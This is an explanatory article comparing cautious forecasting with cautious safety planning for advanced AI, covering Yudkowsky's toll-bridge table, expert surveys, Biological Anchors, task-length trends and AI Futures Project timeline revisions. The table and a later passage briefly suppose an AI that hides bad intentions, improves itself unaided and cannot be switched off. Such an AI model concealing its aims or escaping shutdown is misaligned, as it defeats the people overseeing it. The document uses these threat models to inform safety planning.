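# Conservative assumptions in AI forecasting and safety planning

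## Two opposite meanings of "conservative"

Conservative assumptions are chosen to err on the side of caution. In work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the phrase has two opposite meanings. A conservative forecast leans towards later arrival, slower progress or smaller effects than the evidence might suggest, because the forecaster wants to avoid predicting dramatic changes that never happen. A conservative planning assumption is that AI will arrive earlier, or be more capable, than most people expect. Safety planners adopt it so that their plans still work if that happens.

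### The toll bridge

The usual illustration is a toll bridge, from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an early, nearly book-length study of how to build an AI that benefits people. Someone estimating the bridge's revenue cautiously would assume half the expected traffic, while someone designing it cautiously would assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. The two traffic figures differ by a factor of twenty, and each is sensible for its purpose.

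Data from real toll roads support the lender's pessimism. A review by BITRE (2019), the Australian government's transport research bureau, includes a Standard & Poor's database of 104 toll roads, bridges and tunnels around the world. Their first-year traffic averaged 23% below forecast, and the gap hardly closed over the first five years. On five Australian toll roads, the first-year shortfall averaged 45%, close to the half that Yudkowsky uses. In the international data, the ratio of actual to forecast traffic had a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.26, so a road with half its forecast traffic is about one standard deviation below average. If the ratios follow a bell curve, roughly one road in seven does that badly or worse, so a lender who halves the forecast is being careful but not extreme.

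None of this gives the engineer a reason to build a weaker bridge. An empty bridge loses money, and an overloaded one falls down.

### The 2001 table

Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for AI systems that help people and do not harm them once they can make plans in the real world. He argued that a designer should lean towards assuming that such an AI will depend on nobody and have its own advanced nanotechnology, which would let it build machines molecule by molecule. He reasoned that an AI that stays friendly with that much power will probably also stay friendly if it only runs a city's traffic lights and depends on people for everything, while the reverse may not hold.

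The book then compares the two kinds of caution in six pairs. Several involve takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The last column here gives the error each of the designer's assumptions guards against.

| Cautious for a forecaster | Cautious for a designer | Error the designer avoids |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself slowly and needs human help or real-world trials | AI redesigns its own thinking quickly and by itself | Counting on people to check each change |
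| Self-improvement takes off only near human-level intelligence | A self-modifying system can start to build itself up without general intelligence | Adding safeguards too late |
| Takeoff lasts months or years | Takeoff lasts weeks or hours | Counting on time to notice trouble and respond |
| Friendliness must survive small changes in the AI's intelligence and outlook | Friendliness must survive drastic changes | Trusting good conduct that nobody has tested beyond the present level |
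| AI works within the world economy and must cooperate with people to survive | AI has its own nanotechnology and needs nobody | Relying on trade, bargains or threats |
| Someone can always pull the plug on the first version | The first version to pass human level must contain no error beyond repair | Relying on trial and error |

The pairs on self-improvement and takeoff length concern the loss of different protections. If an AI redesigns itself without help, a safety method that needs a person to inspect every version fails even if the process takes a year. If the process takes hours, a person who inspects every version may still have no time to act.

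One pair of assumptions concerns when the danger begins. Yudkowsky assumed that a system far below human intelligence could already be growing more intelligent. A team might leave safeguards out of such a system because it seems too simple to matter. He also doubted that any safeguard could last through a takeoff that began in a sufficiently stupid system, and gave this as an example of an assumption so cautious that it makes the problem impossible.

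The pair on the economy means that a planner cannot count on an AI behaving well because it has to buy electricity and sell its services, even though people mostly behave well towards those whose help they need. The pair on the plug means that a planner cannot count on switching the AI off either, and it is the most demanding of the six. Yudkowsky accepted, as every programmer does, that first versions have bugs, so the requirement covers only errors that nobody can repair afterwards. Elsewhere in the book, the builders may assume that they will make mistakes, so long as they concentrate on an AI that can find and fix them.

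### Stakes, probability and belief

Yudkowsky had a further reason to prepare for the powerful system, which was how many people it could affect. The traffic-control AI holds the lives of a few million drivers and pedestrians in its hands, and the AI with nanotechnology holds billions. Suppose the numbers are three million and six billion, the second being about the world's population in 2001. To weigh a scenario, multiply its probability by the number of people it affects:

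- certain traffic-control AI: 100% × 3 million = 3 million
- unlikely powerful AI: 0.1% × 6 billion = 6 million

So a 0.1% chance of the powerful AI matters at least as much as a certainty of the modest one. The break-even probability is the smaller stake divided by the larger, which is 0.05% with these numbers. Yudkowsky's 0.1% is a round figure for "a few million over a few billion".

The calculation is crude. It treats everyone affected as equally affected, though losing a city's traffic lights is far less serious than losing the future of humanity. It also ignores whether preparation would make a difference. A well-known weakness is that anyone can make a tiny probability outweigh everything else by imagining a large enough disaster. Yudkowsky disowned the strict arithmetic but kept the looser claim that people deciding which scenarios to prepare for should consider the stakes as well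 as the odds, which is hard to dispute.

In the next section of the book, Yudkowsky writes that a very powerful AI after an extremely rapid takeoff is "actually the most likely scenario", as well as the cautious one to assume and the one with the highest stakes. This makes the table easy to misread. A reader who finds the forecast far-fetched may also reject the planning rule, although the rule would apply even if the forecast were wrong.

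One passage shows the rule working on its own. Yudkowsky expected the first AIs to run on ordinary computers in which several identical processors share the work, but he still thought it fair to demand that the safety method also work on unreliable, mismatched hardware in which radiation flips stray bits. He reasoned that a method too fragile to survive a flipped bit is probably too fragile to survive an AI rewriting its own mind, and that the extra strength might take little effort to add. In a second table in the book, the designer likewise assumes that an AI could hide bad intentions if it tried, that a single unfriendly AI among millions could do severe damage, and even that the programmers have made fundamental philosophical errors.

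### Cautious prediction and cautious decision

Two decades later, *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (Bensinger, 2023) used the bridge example again, in an argument about why machine-learning researchers did so little about risks that many of them said they took seriously. It cited a 2022 survey of researchers who had published at two leading conferences. Of those who answered, 48% gave at least a 10% probability to advanced AI having an extremely bad long-term effect, such as human extinction. Only 17% of the people contacted replied, and commenters objected that worried researchers were probably more likely to take part. Even so, the answers were hard to reconcile with how calm the field was.

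Bensinger thought part of the explanation was that people confused predicting a technology's effects with deciding what to do about it. A forecaster can sound careful by predicting modest effects, but a decision-maker is careful only by "not gambling the future on your technology being low-impact". Researchers who saw themselves purely as forecasters left extreme outcomes out of the conversation because they sounded outlandish, and decisions were then based on the outcomes that remained. Bensinger gave the example of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who in 2018 put the chance of a very fast takeoff at about 30%. People who adopted Christiano's general outlook seldom planned as though a fast takeoff had anything like a 30% chance, and seldom explained why they disagreed with the number.

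Bensinger also distinguished two kinds of cautious prediction. One is rigorous and circumspect, while the other assumes without argument that everything will stay normal and familiar. Both can produce the same forecast. For example, two people might expect AI to stay near human level for decades, one because they have worked out that chips, electricity or data will run short, and the other because the alternative seems too much like science fiction. Only the first can say what evidence would change the forecast. The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists an attitude similar to the second among common mistakes: treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

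A commenter on Bensinger's post gave a less flattering explanation of why predictors and deciders diverge, using invented numbers. In the first case, a pundit believes there is a 10% chance that AI destroys everything, and the pundit's words affect only the pundit's own reputation. Sounding the alarm brings almost no reward if disaster comes, because nobody would survive to give the pundit credit, and it brings embarrassment in the 90% of cases where nothing happens. The commenter scores alarm at −4.4 and calm at +0.8, so the pundit stays calm. In the second case, the pundit's belief is still 10%, but sounding the alarm raises the chance of a serious response from 2% to 2.5%, and a serious response gives humanity a 20% chance of surviving a catastrophe it would otherwise not survive. Alarm then improves humanity's chance of survival by 10% × 0.5% × 20%, or one in ten thousand, which far outweighs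 the pundit's reputation.

#### The objection that futurists overdramatise

Some people in the discussion disputed that modest predictions come from vanity or timidity. Futurists tend to overdramatise, so a reader who wants accuracy has good reason to tone down their predictions. One commenter mentioned that a sober forecaster might apply the rules of thumb that no existential catastrophe has happened before and that new technologies always level off. On this view, worrying that an AI will invent nanotechnology is like worrying that a bridge will speed up its traffic a million times.

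The reply was that the correction for people's taste for drama belongs inside the estimate. Someone who arrives at a 10% chance of catastrophe should already have made that correction, so discounting the 10% again when deciding what to do would make it twice.

The sceptic replied, fairly, that treating a 10% risk as a 10% risk is not conservative in the bridge-builder's sense, because a bridge-builder adds a margin on top of the best estimate. Bensinger had conceded this, writing that real conservatism would mean hedging against dangers with a chance of one in a thousand or less, as designers of bridges and cars routinely do. Bensinger's post asked people only to act on the one-in-ten probabilities they already said they believed. The toll bridge example therefore supports a stronger policy than the one Bensinger used it to defend, and a person can reject the stronger policy and still accept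 Bensinger's.

Another commenter thought the comparison with a bridge was bad because engineers have plenty of data on traffic, whereas people disagree widely about what an advanced AI will be able to do. Engineers know what a truck weighs and can calculate the load when heavy trucks stand bumper to bumper in every lane. The objection is serious because the load on a bridge has a physical limit, and nobody has worked out a similar limit for AI. The designer's column in the 2001 table therefore consists of judgements rather than calculations. But not knowing how capable an AI could become is a poor reason to design for a weak one.

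The evidence on whether futurists exaggerate is mixed. Dan Luu scored the old predictions of well-known futurists and found that Alvin Toffler often declared a trend important just before it stopped, while the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's bad ones. By contrast, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. A forecaster who always bets against change can also keep a perfect score until an important change happens.

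### Timelines, AGI and takeoff

To move from the general principle to a plan, a reader needs a few terms that forecasters use often but not always in the same way.

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. In conversation, people shorten it to one year ("AGI in 2030"), which is usually the median, the date by which AI has a 50% chance of reaching the milestone. Similarly, the 10th percentile is the date by which it has a 10% chance, and the 90th is the date by which it has a 90% chance.

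A forecast from August 2026 shows how to read percentiles. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the three forecasters gives a 60% chance that this happens by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. January 2030 is therefore the 60th percentile, and the median is somewhat earlier. The remaining 20% covers every date after January 2035 and the chance that it never happens. The forecast assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

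The forecaster got these numbers by lowering the 70% and nearly 90% given by the group's mathematical model, which seemed too confident given everything the model might have left out. The resulting forecast is conservative in the plain sense, and reasonable. Someone who needs to have safeguards working in time will read the same distribution differently, because the early end matters most for that purpose, and a 10th percentile can be years earlier than the median.

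Medians also move. In the AI Futures Project's previous update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. A plan tied to a single year would have needed rewriting each time the median moved. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord goes further, arguing that most people should hold neither short nor long timelines. He reasons that well-informed experts have disagreed so much and for so long that the reasonable response is a distribution broad enough to give real weight to all their views.

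Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Because "most" and "people" are vague, the term can refer to very different milestones. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI, which can handle the mental tasks that most people typically perform, from full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, including the kind that produces new scientific theories and symphonies. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. In charts of its changing forecasts, the AI Futures Project uses "AGI" only for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Two forecasters who expect the same future could therefore give AGI dates several years apart.

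People define the milestone of transformative AI by its effects on the world. It is AI that brings change on the scale of a new era, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. An AI that was good enough at research but poor at everything else could be transformative without being general.

Finally, calling a takeoff fast or slow requires defining its start and end. In 2001, Yudkowsky counted months or years as slow. Legg's three to six years, measured between different endpoints, would be slow by that standard, yet few governments could write and enforce a new AI law in much less time. In the August 2026 update, the forecaster who gave the 60% and 80% figures considered upper limits of two, five and ten years, among other possibilities, for the time from the Automated Coder to an AI that matches the top experts.

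A planner has to make assumptions about when the first dangerous AI systems might arrive, how capable they will be on arrival, and how fast they will improve afterwards. A conservative forecaster leans towards late arrival, modest capabilities and gradual improvement, while a conservative planner leans towards early arrival, powerful capabilities and sudden improvement. How early the planner should assume also depends on how long the safeguards take to build. The three assumptions are separate, because AI could arrive late and then improve within weeks, or arrive soon and improve for a decade at a pace that people can follow. It is therefore easy to be cautious about one and careless about the others. For example, a laboratory that hurries to have its safeguards ready by next year, but counts on having several years after that to correct its mistakes, is preparing for early arrival while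 relying on gradual improvement.

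## Stating what is forecast, and where caution enters the estimate

A forecaster has to choose a milestone and a method before giving a date for advanced AI. Either choice can move the date by decades, and caution can influence both, sometimes in ways that are easy to overlook.

### The milestone

In October 2023, the team behind the 2022 survey that Bensinger cited ran a larger one, with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that one group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while another estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

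The dates forecast for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every job are 69 years apart. They ought to be close, because jobs consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Slow adoption by employers cannot explain the gap, because people answering both questions were told to consider only what would be feasible. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they point out that the questions differed in other ways. People in the occupations group first gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job may have made full automation seem further off.

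The form of the question changes the forecast even when the milestone is the same. Half the respondents received fixed years and gave a probability for each, such as the chance that machines can do every task within 20 years. The other half received fixed probabilities and gave a year for each. For the all-tasks milestone, people given years reached a 50% chance after 34 years (2057), while people given probabilities reached it after 17 (2040). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, puts the usual effect of wording at 10 to 15 years, slightly less than the 17-year gap in this survey.

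Sarma and colleagues also distinguish three events that people often confuse: when an AI with a given ability first exists, when many people use it, and when it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. The gaps can be long. American factories began to adopt electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, although software spreads much faster than electric motors. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects little effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

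Forecasters can be cautious by choosing a demanding milestone, without changing any numbers in the estimate. A forecaster who wants to avoid embarrassment can predict the full automation of labour and get a date in the next century. But a safety planner needs a date for the first AI that could do serious damage, and Sarma and colleagues warn that such an AI may come before AGI, however AGI is defined. Prediction markets have the opposite bias because a judge must be able to verify the milestone, which usually means an easier milestone and an earlier date.

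### How a survey produces a date

Each person in the 2023 survey gave three pairs of numbers, each consisting of a year and the probability of reaching a milestone by then. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The survey's median is the year in which the average reaches 50%. For example, if three people give a milestone a 90%, 45% and 15% chance by 2047, the average is 50% and the survey's median is 2047, although that is not the median year for any of the three.

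Someone designing such a survey can get a later date by asking how likely a milestone is by a given year, instead of asking for the year when it reaches a given probability, or by asking about jobs instead of tasks. The date also depends on who answers. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. Indirect questions give an earlier date. When researchers estimated how much of the progress needed for human-level performance their own field had made during their careers, a simple projection put the remaining time at 19 years, compared with 24 when they answered the all-tasks question directly.

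Survey results can also shift suddenly. The all-tasks median moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, and then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a lot about when AI would become smarter than people, so such a survey mostly collects quick impressions from people who know the technology well.

### How computing power produces a date

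In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate when someone would be able to afford enough computation to train a transformative AI, rather than rely on impressions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains the steps in a guide to her report, known as *Biological Anchors*.

Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would need with the methods of 2020, using the human brain as a guide. She measured computation in floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic. Nobody knows which biological process is the right comparison, so she used several and weighted each one. Three of the comparisons assume an AI about as powerful as a brain but differ in how long the AI must work before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse.

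| Comparison | Typical operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain growing up, to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized AI, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| AI with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized AI, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized AI, feedback within weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
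| All the nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all of these are far too low. Cotra then projected how much computation a developer could afford. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the biggest national economy. Combining this projection with her estimate of the computation required gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

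Any part of Cotra's estimate can be made more cautious. More weight on evolution, slower progress in algorithms, a lower limit on spending, or a larger reserve for the unknown would each make the date later. Her best guess was a median of 2050. Her conservative settings moved it 40 years later, to 2090, and her aggressive settings moved it 10 years earlier, to 2040.

The most important cautious assumption was part of Cotra's best guess. Her main source on algorithms had found that the computation needed to match an old image-recognition system halved about every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time, partly because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test of that kind, whereas nobody could yet aim at transformative AI. She said that she had spent the least time on this input and that others might adjust it the other way. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026),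 a blogger's look back at the report, traces most of the report's error to this input. Algorithms improved about threefold a year instead of by the 30% Cotra assumed. Together with faster growth in computing, that made useful computation grow 10.7 times a year instead of 3.6.

It would be easy to blame Cotra's caution for the whole mistake, but a rough calculation gives it a smaller share. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Suppose the target is 3 × 10³⁴, the most heavily weighted row of the table, and ignore the limits on spending:

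- at the forecast growth of 3.6 times a year, the gap closes in about 21 years
- with the 16-month halving time left as Cotra found it, growth is about 4.6 times a year and the gap closes in about 17 years
- at the observed growth of 10.7 times a year, it closes in about 11 years

So the deliberate caution accounts for a little over three of the nine or ten years. Most of the rest came from relying on an already easy image-recognition task, which had less room for improvement than tasks at the frontier. A forecaster who used the source without adjusting it would still have predicted a date that was much too late.

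#### Bounds, and the objection to the whole approach

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021) that people should not read Cotra's report as naming a likely year. He agreed that nobody would build transformative AI by the brute-force training whose cost Cotra estimated, and that a shortage of data or research talent might delay it even with plenty of computing power. He found the report useful for ruling things out. Developers could probably afford the largest training run anyone could imagine needing by 2060, so he would be mildly surprised if they had not built transformative AI by then. He put the probability at 50%, and would have found anything from 25% to 75% reasonable. His lower bound for 2036 is more useful to a safety planner than the 2060 median. He gave at least 10% and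 thought a lower figure was hard to defend.

Yudkowsky thought the report should not set bounds either. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) consists of invented conversations, including one with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 expected human-level AI by 2010, when supercomputers would match the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That comparison fails because brains and computers use energy so differently. They also use computation differently, and Yudkowsky thinks people accept comparisons of computing power only because they know less about computation. To predict the date, a forecaster would need to know how quickly people are learning to build AI and how much computing power each level of knowledge requires, and nobody knows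 either.

One of the invented characters replies that a humble, unsure person should at least centre the estimate on the biological figure, for lack of anything better. Yudkowsky answers that the lack of better numbers does not make an irrelevant one a sensible starting point. This is a fair warning about false caution, because a wide range around a poor central guess may look modest but still takes that guess for granted.

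In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky argued that the report should inform a forecast, not replace it. Astral Codex Ten notes that progress has since followed the growth in computation fairly smoothly, as Cotra assumed, and that no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected had overturned the calculation by 2026. But Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error. He had argued that AGI would come before 2050 because either the current methods would succeed early or researchers would find better ones.

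### How a trend in task length produces a date

Forecasters can now measure what AI systems do instead of starting from the brain. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives them software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a chosen success rate, such as 50% or 80%. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and it has doubled faster with more recent models.

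To turn this into a date, the forecaster decides how long a task an AI must manage to reach the milestone, counts the doublings needed to get there, and multiplies by the time each doubling takes:

date = today + log₂(required task length ÷ current task length) × doubling time

Suppose that in April 2026 the best model could do three-hour tasks at 80% reliability, and that the milestone requires doing tasks of one work-year, or 2,000 hours. Those tasks are 667 times as long, which is 9.4 doublings, or about 38 months at four months per doubling. The table shows how the estimate changes if the milestone requires longer tasks or each doubling takes longer.

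| Required task length | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 38 months: June 2029 | 52 months: August 2030 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 44 months: December 2029 | 60 months: April 2031 |

Tripling the requirement adds only six to nine months, because it takes fewer than two extra doublings. Measurement errors have a similarly small effect. If tidy test tasks overstate the models' ability tenfold, so that they can manage only 18 minutes of ordinary work, the correction adds 3.3 doublings, or 13 to 18 months. A longer doubling time matters more, because it lengthens every doubling. Going back to the older seven-month trend would move the one-work-year date to October 2031.

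A cautious forecaster can therefore require longer tasks, require higher reliability (which shortens the tasks that current models can manage), or assume that task length doubles more slowly. All three make the forecast date later, and slower doubling usually delays it the most.

#### If growth is faster than exponential

The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a reason to expect later doublings to take less time. If AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, the measured task length must at some point rise sharply towards infinity. A person who can manage a one-year project may also need few new skills to manage a two-year one.

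Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months. The 9.4 doublings then take 25 months instead of 38. If the trend continued, AI would pass every finite task length within 40 months, because 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on adds up to 40. Whether the milestone requires one work-year or three would then hardly matter. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the last, reaching one work-year would take 58 months.

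Nobody can yet tell from the data whether AI progress follows a plain exponential or an accelerating trend. In December 2025 Kokotajlo found that assuming a plain exponential delayed his date for an Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, found that changing this assumption alone in the AI Futures Project's model could move the date from 2028 to 2049. A forecaster who chooses the plain exponential because it seems more sober may be adding more caution to the estimate with that choice than with any other.

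### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

The AI Futures Model starts from the task-length trend and adds factors that the simple formula leaves out. It converts an assumed task length for an Automated Coder into the effective computation required (computation adjusted for the quality of the algorithms), then projects how quickly a leading company will reach that level. Shortages of chips, money, electricity or staff slow the projected progress, while AI that helps with AI research speeds it up. Running the model many times with different settings produces a distribution of dates.

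The first version, in December 2025, gave later dates than the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario the same group had published that April. With Eli Lifland's middle settings, a similar coding milestone moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About one year of the delay came from revised settings, mostly for task length. Two more came from expecting less help from AI before the milestone, partly because the old model had left out how research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and partly because of a bug. Slower growth in computing and staff added another year, and so did accounting for the computation used in experiments. The group says these improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

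The next two revisions made the dates earlier:

| Published | Main changes | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | New model with less early help from AI and slower growth in resources | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | New task-length data, faster doubling, and for Kokotajlo a lower requirement | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Coding speed-up and revenue added as inputs | November 2027 | January 2030 |

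In April the AI Futures Project switched to a new version of METR's measurements and added results for recently released models, which had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required task length from three work-years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, so impressive. His old and new assumptions are the two extremes in the table of task lengths above, where they differ by about 22 months. His median moved by about a year and a half, so the simple formula roughly reproduces his revision.

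By August the group had become less happy with task length as the main input. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that nobody knows which length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does, and that people disagree widely about how fast the trend will accelerate. The group preferred to measure how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. A speedup factor of 1 means no help, so they extrapolated the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028.

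This method has its own weak point, the estimate of the present speed-up. A METR study found factors of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff, who may well exaggerate, reported an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a present speed-up of 1.04 gives a forecast of April 2030, and a speed-up of 4 gives September 2027. That range is fairly narrow given how far apart the measurements are, but it is too wide for a plan that depends on a particular year.

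The revenue method extrapolates the growth in AI companies' sales until those sales make up most of the world economy. In December 2025 the leading companies had sales of about $20 billion a year, growing about fourfold annually. At that rate, sales would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The obvious objection is that growth levelled off in every earlier fast-growing industry.

The August forecasts combine task length, coding speed-up and revenue, and the forecasters found it encouraging that all three gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each input only sets how much effective computation an Automated Coder needs. The rest of the model, including any mistakes in it, is the same for all three.

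### Shading the estimate

Shading an estimate means deliberately moving it in the direction that seems safer. A simple rule against shading is to estimate as accurately as possible and add caution only when deciding what to do. The toll bridge shows why this rule is attractive, since a traffic forecast shaded to suit the lender is dangerous for the engineer to use. Sarma and colleagues make the related point that two people who accept the same forecast may still decide differently because their aims and tolerance for risk differ.

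Small amounts of caution also multiply. In the task-length calculation, suppose a forecaster chooses the slower doubling time, the longer requirement and the tenfold allowance for measurement error. Each choice is defensible. Separately, they would add 14, 6 and 13 months to the wait, but together they add 41, extending it from 38 months to 79. A reader who sees only the final date, November 2032, cannot tell that about half the wait comes from caution.

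Forecasters still adjust their models' results, sometimes for good reasons. In December 2025 Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030, which Lifland moved to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and for shortages of training data that the model left out. This drew on experience with the group's previous model, whose result Lifland had moved from December 2028 to 2030. The better model later suggested that 2030 was closer. If a method tends to leave out causes of delay, correcting for them should be called an improvement in accuracy rather than caution.

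Karnofsky's adjustment is harder to defend. On most subjects, Karnofsky would translate mild surprise into a probability of 60% to 65%, but chose 50% for transformative AI by 2060 because such a dramatic claim carries a burden of proof. If that burden exists because dramatic predictions usually fail, it is evidence and belongs in the estimate. If it means that people should hold themselves to a higher standard when making dramatic claims in public, it concerns how to argue, and a planner would be better off with the original figure. Kokotajlo wrote of wanting to "err on the side of caution" and took that to mean somewhat longer timelines, which is caution in forecasting rather than in planning.

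The rule should therefore allow a forecaster to correct for errors that the method is likely to make, but not to adjust for how bad it would be to be wrong. One way to check an adjustment is to ask what evidence would remove it. Lifland, for example, could drop the allowance for data shortages if companies showed that they had enough data. An adjustment made to avoid looking foolish fails this check, because no discovery about AI would remove it.

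Doubts about a model may justify correcting its forecast, but they are usually a reason to widen the distribution rather than move it later. Widening makes early dates more likely, while moving the distribution later makes them less likely. For example, a bell curve with its median at the start of 2030 and a standard deviation of three years gives a 16% chance of arrival by the start of 2027. Moving the curve 18 months later cuts that chance to 7%, whereas keeping the median and widening the standard deviation to four years raises it to 23%. Kokotajlo widened his distribution in December 2025, keeping the median and giving more weight to both very early and very late dates. Cotra's report had too narrow a distribution because it treated inputs such as the pace of algorithmic progress as single numbers. Astral Codex Ten points out that the report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early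 as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

One good use of deliberately cautious assumptions in a model is to show that a conclusion holds even under them. METR's note labels three assumptions as conservative: task lengths do not grow faster than exponentially, AI never automates all of AI research, and plentiful work on automated tasks cannot make up for a shortage of work on the others. Under the last assumption, the tasks left to people limit the speed of research. If AI does half the tasks almost instantly, research goes twice as fast, and if it does 99% of them, research goes a hundred times as fast. Even with these assumptions, the median date for 99% automation was 2032. Kwa concluded that powerful AI is likely by the mid-2030s even without the faster feedback that the AI Futures Project expects, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

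Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model, and says that one of its other simplifications, about how far computing power can substitute for researchers, makes the date earlier. But readers can see the cautious assumptions and undo them. The result can be used to answer someone who thinks early dates depend on extravagant assumptions. It would be a mistake to use 2032 as the deadline for safeguards, because the three labelled assumptions all tend to make the forecast date later.

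## How cautious forecasts have fared

Since 2021, forecasters of almost every kind have underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve, and the most cautious have usually been furthest off. But those who expected little change in jobs and economic output have been right so far.

### Test scores

Todd compared how different groups' AI forecasts fared over the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Someone who assumed that what these leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

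Todd's forecasts also proved too slow. In August 2025 Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public whom the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys about AI. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, and expected a best score of 32% by the end of 2026. The actual best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, close to the 97% Todd had expected in 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average in every group, but models reached 53% a year earlier.

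The Forecasting Research Institute had run an earlier tournament in 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields made predictions about threats to humanity. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have an answer so far. On four measures of AI progress, both groups had thought what actually happened was less than 50% likely.

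| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' median date was 2035 and the experts' was 2030.

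The four misses in the same direction may come from a single mistake, since all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved. If the outcomes had been independent, their joint probability would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. At the other extreme, if the gold medal could come only in a world where the other three also happened, the joint probability is that of the gold medal alone, which was 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. So the experts were too cautious but not absurdly so, while the superforecasters' estimates are hard to defend on either calculation.

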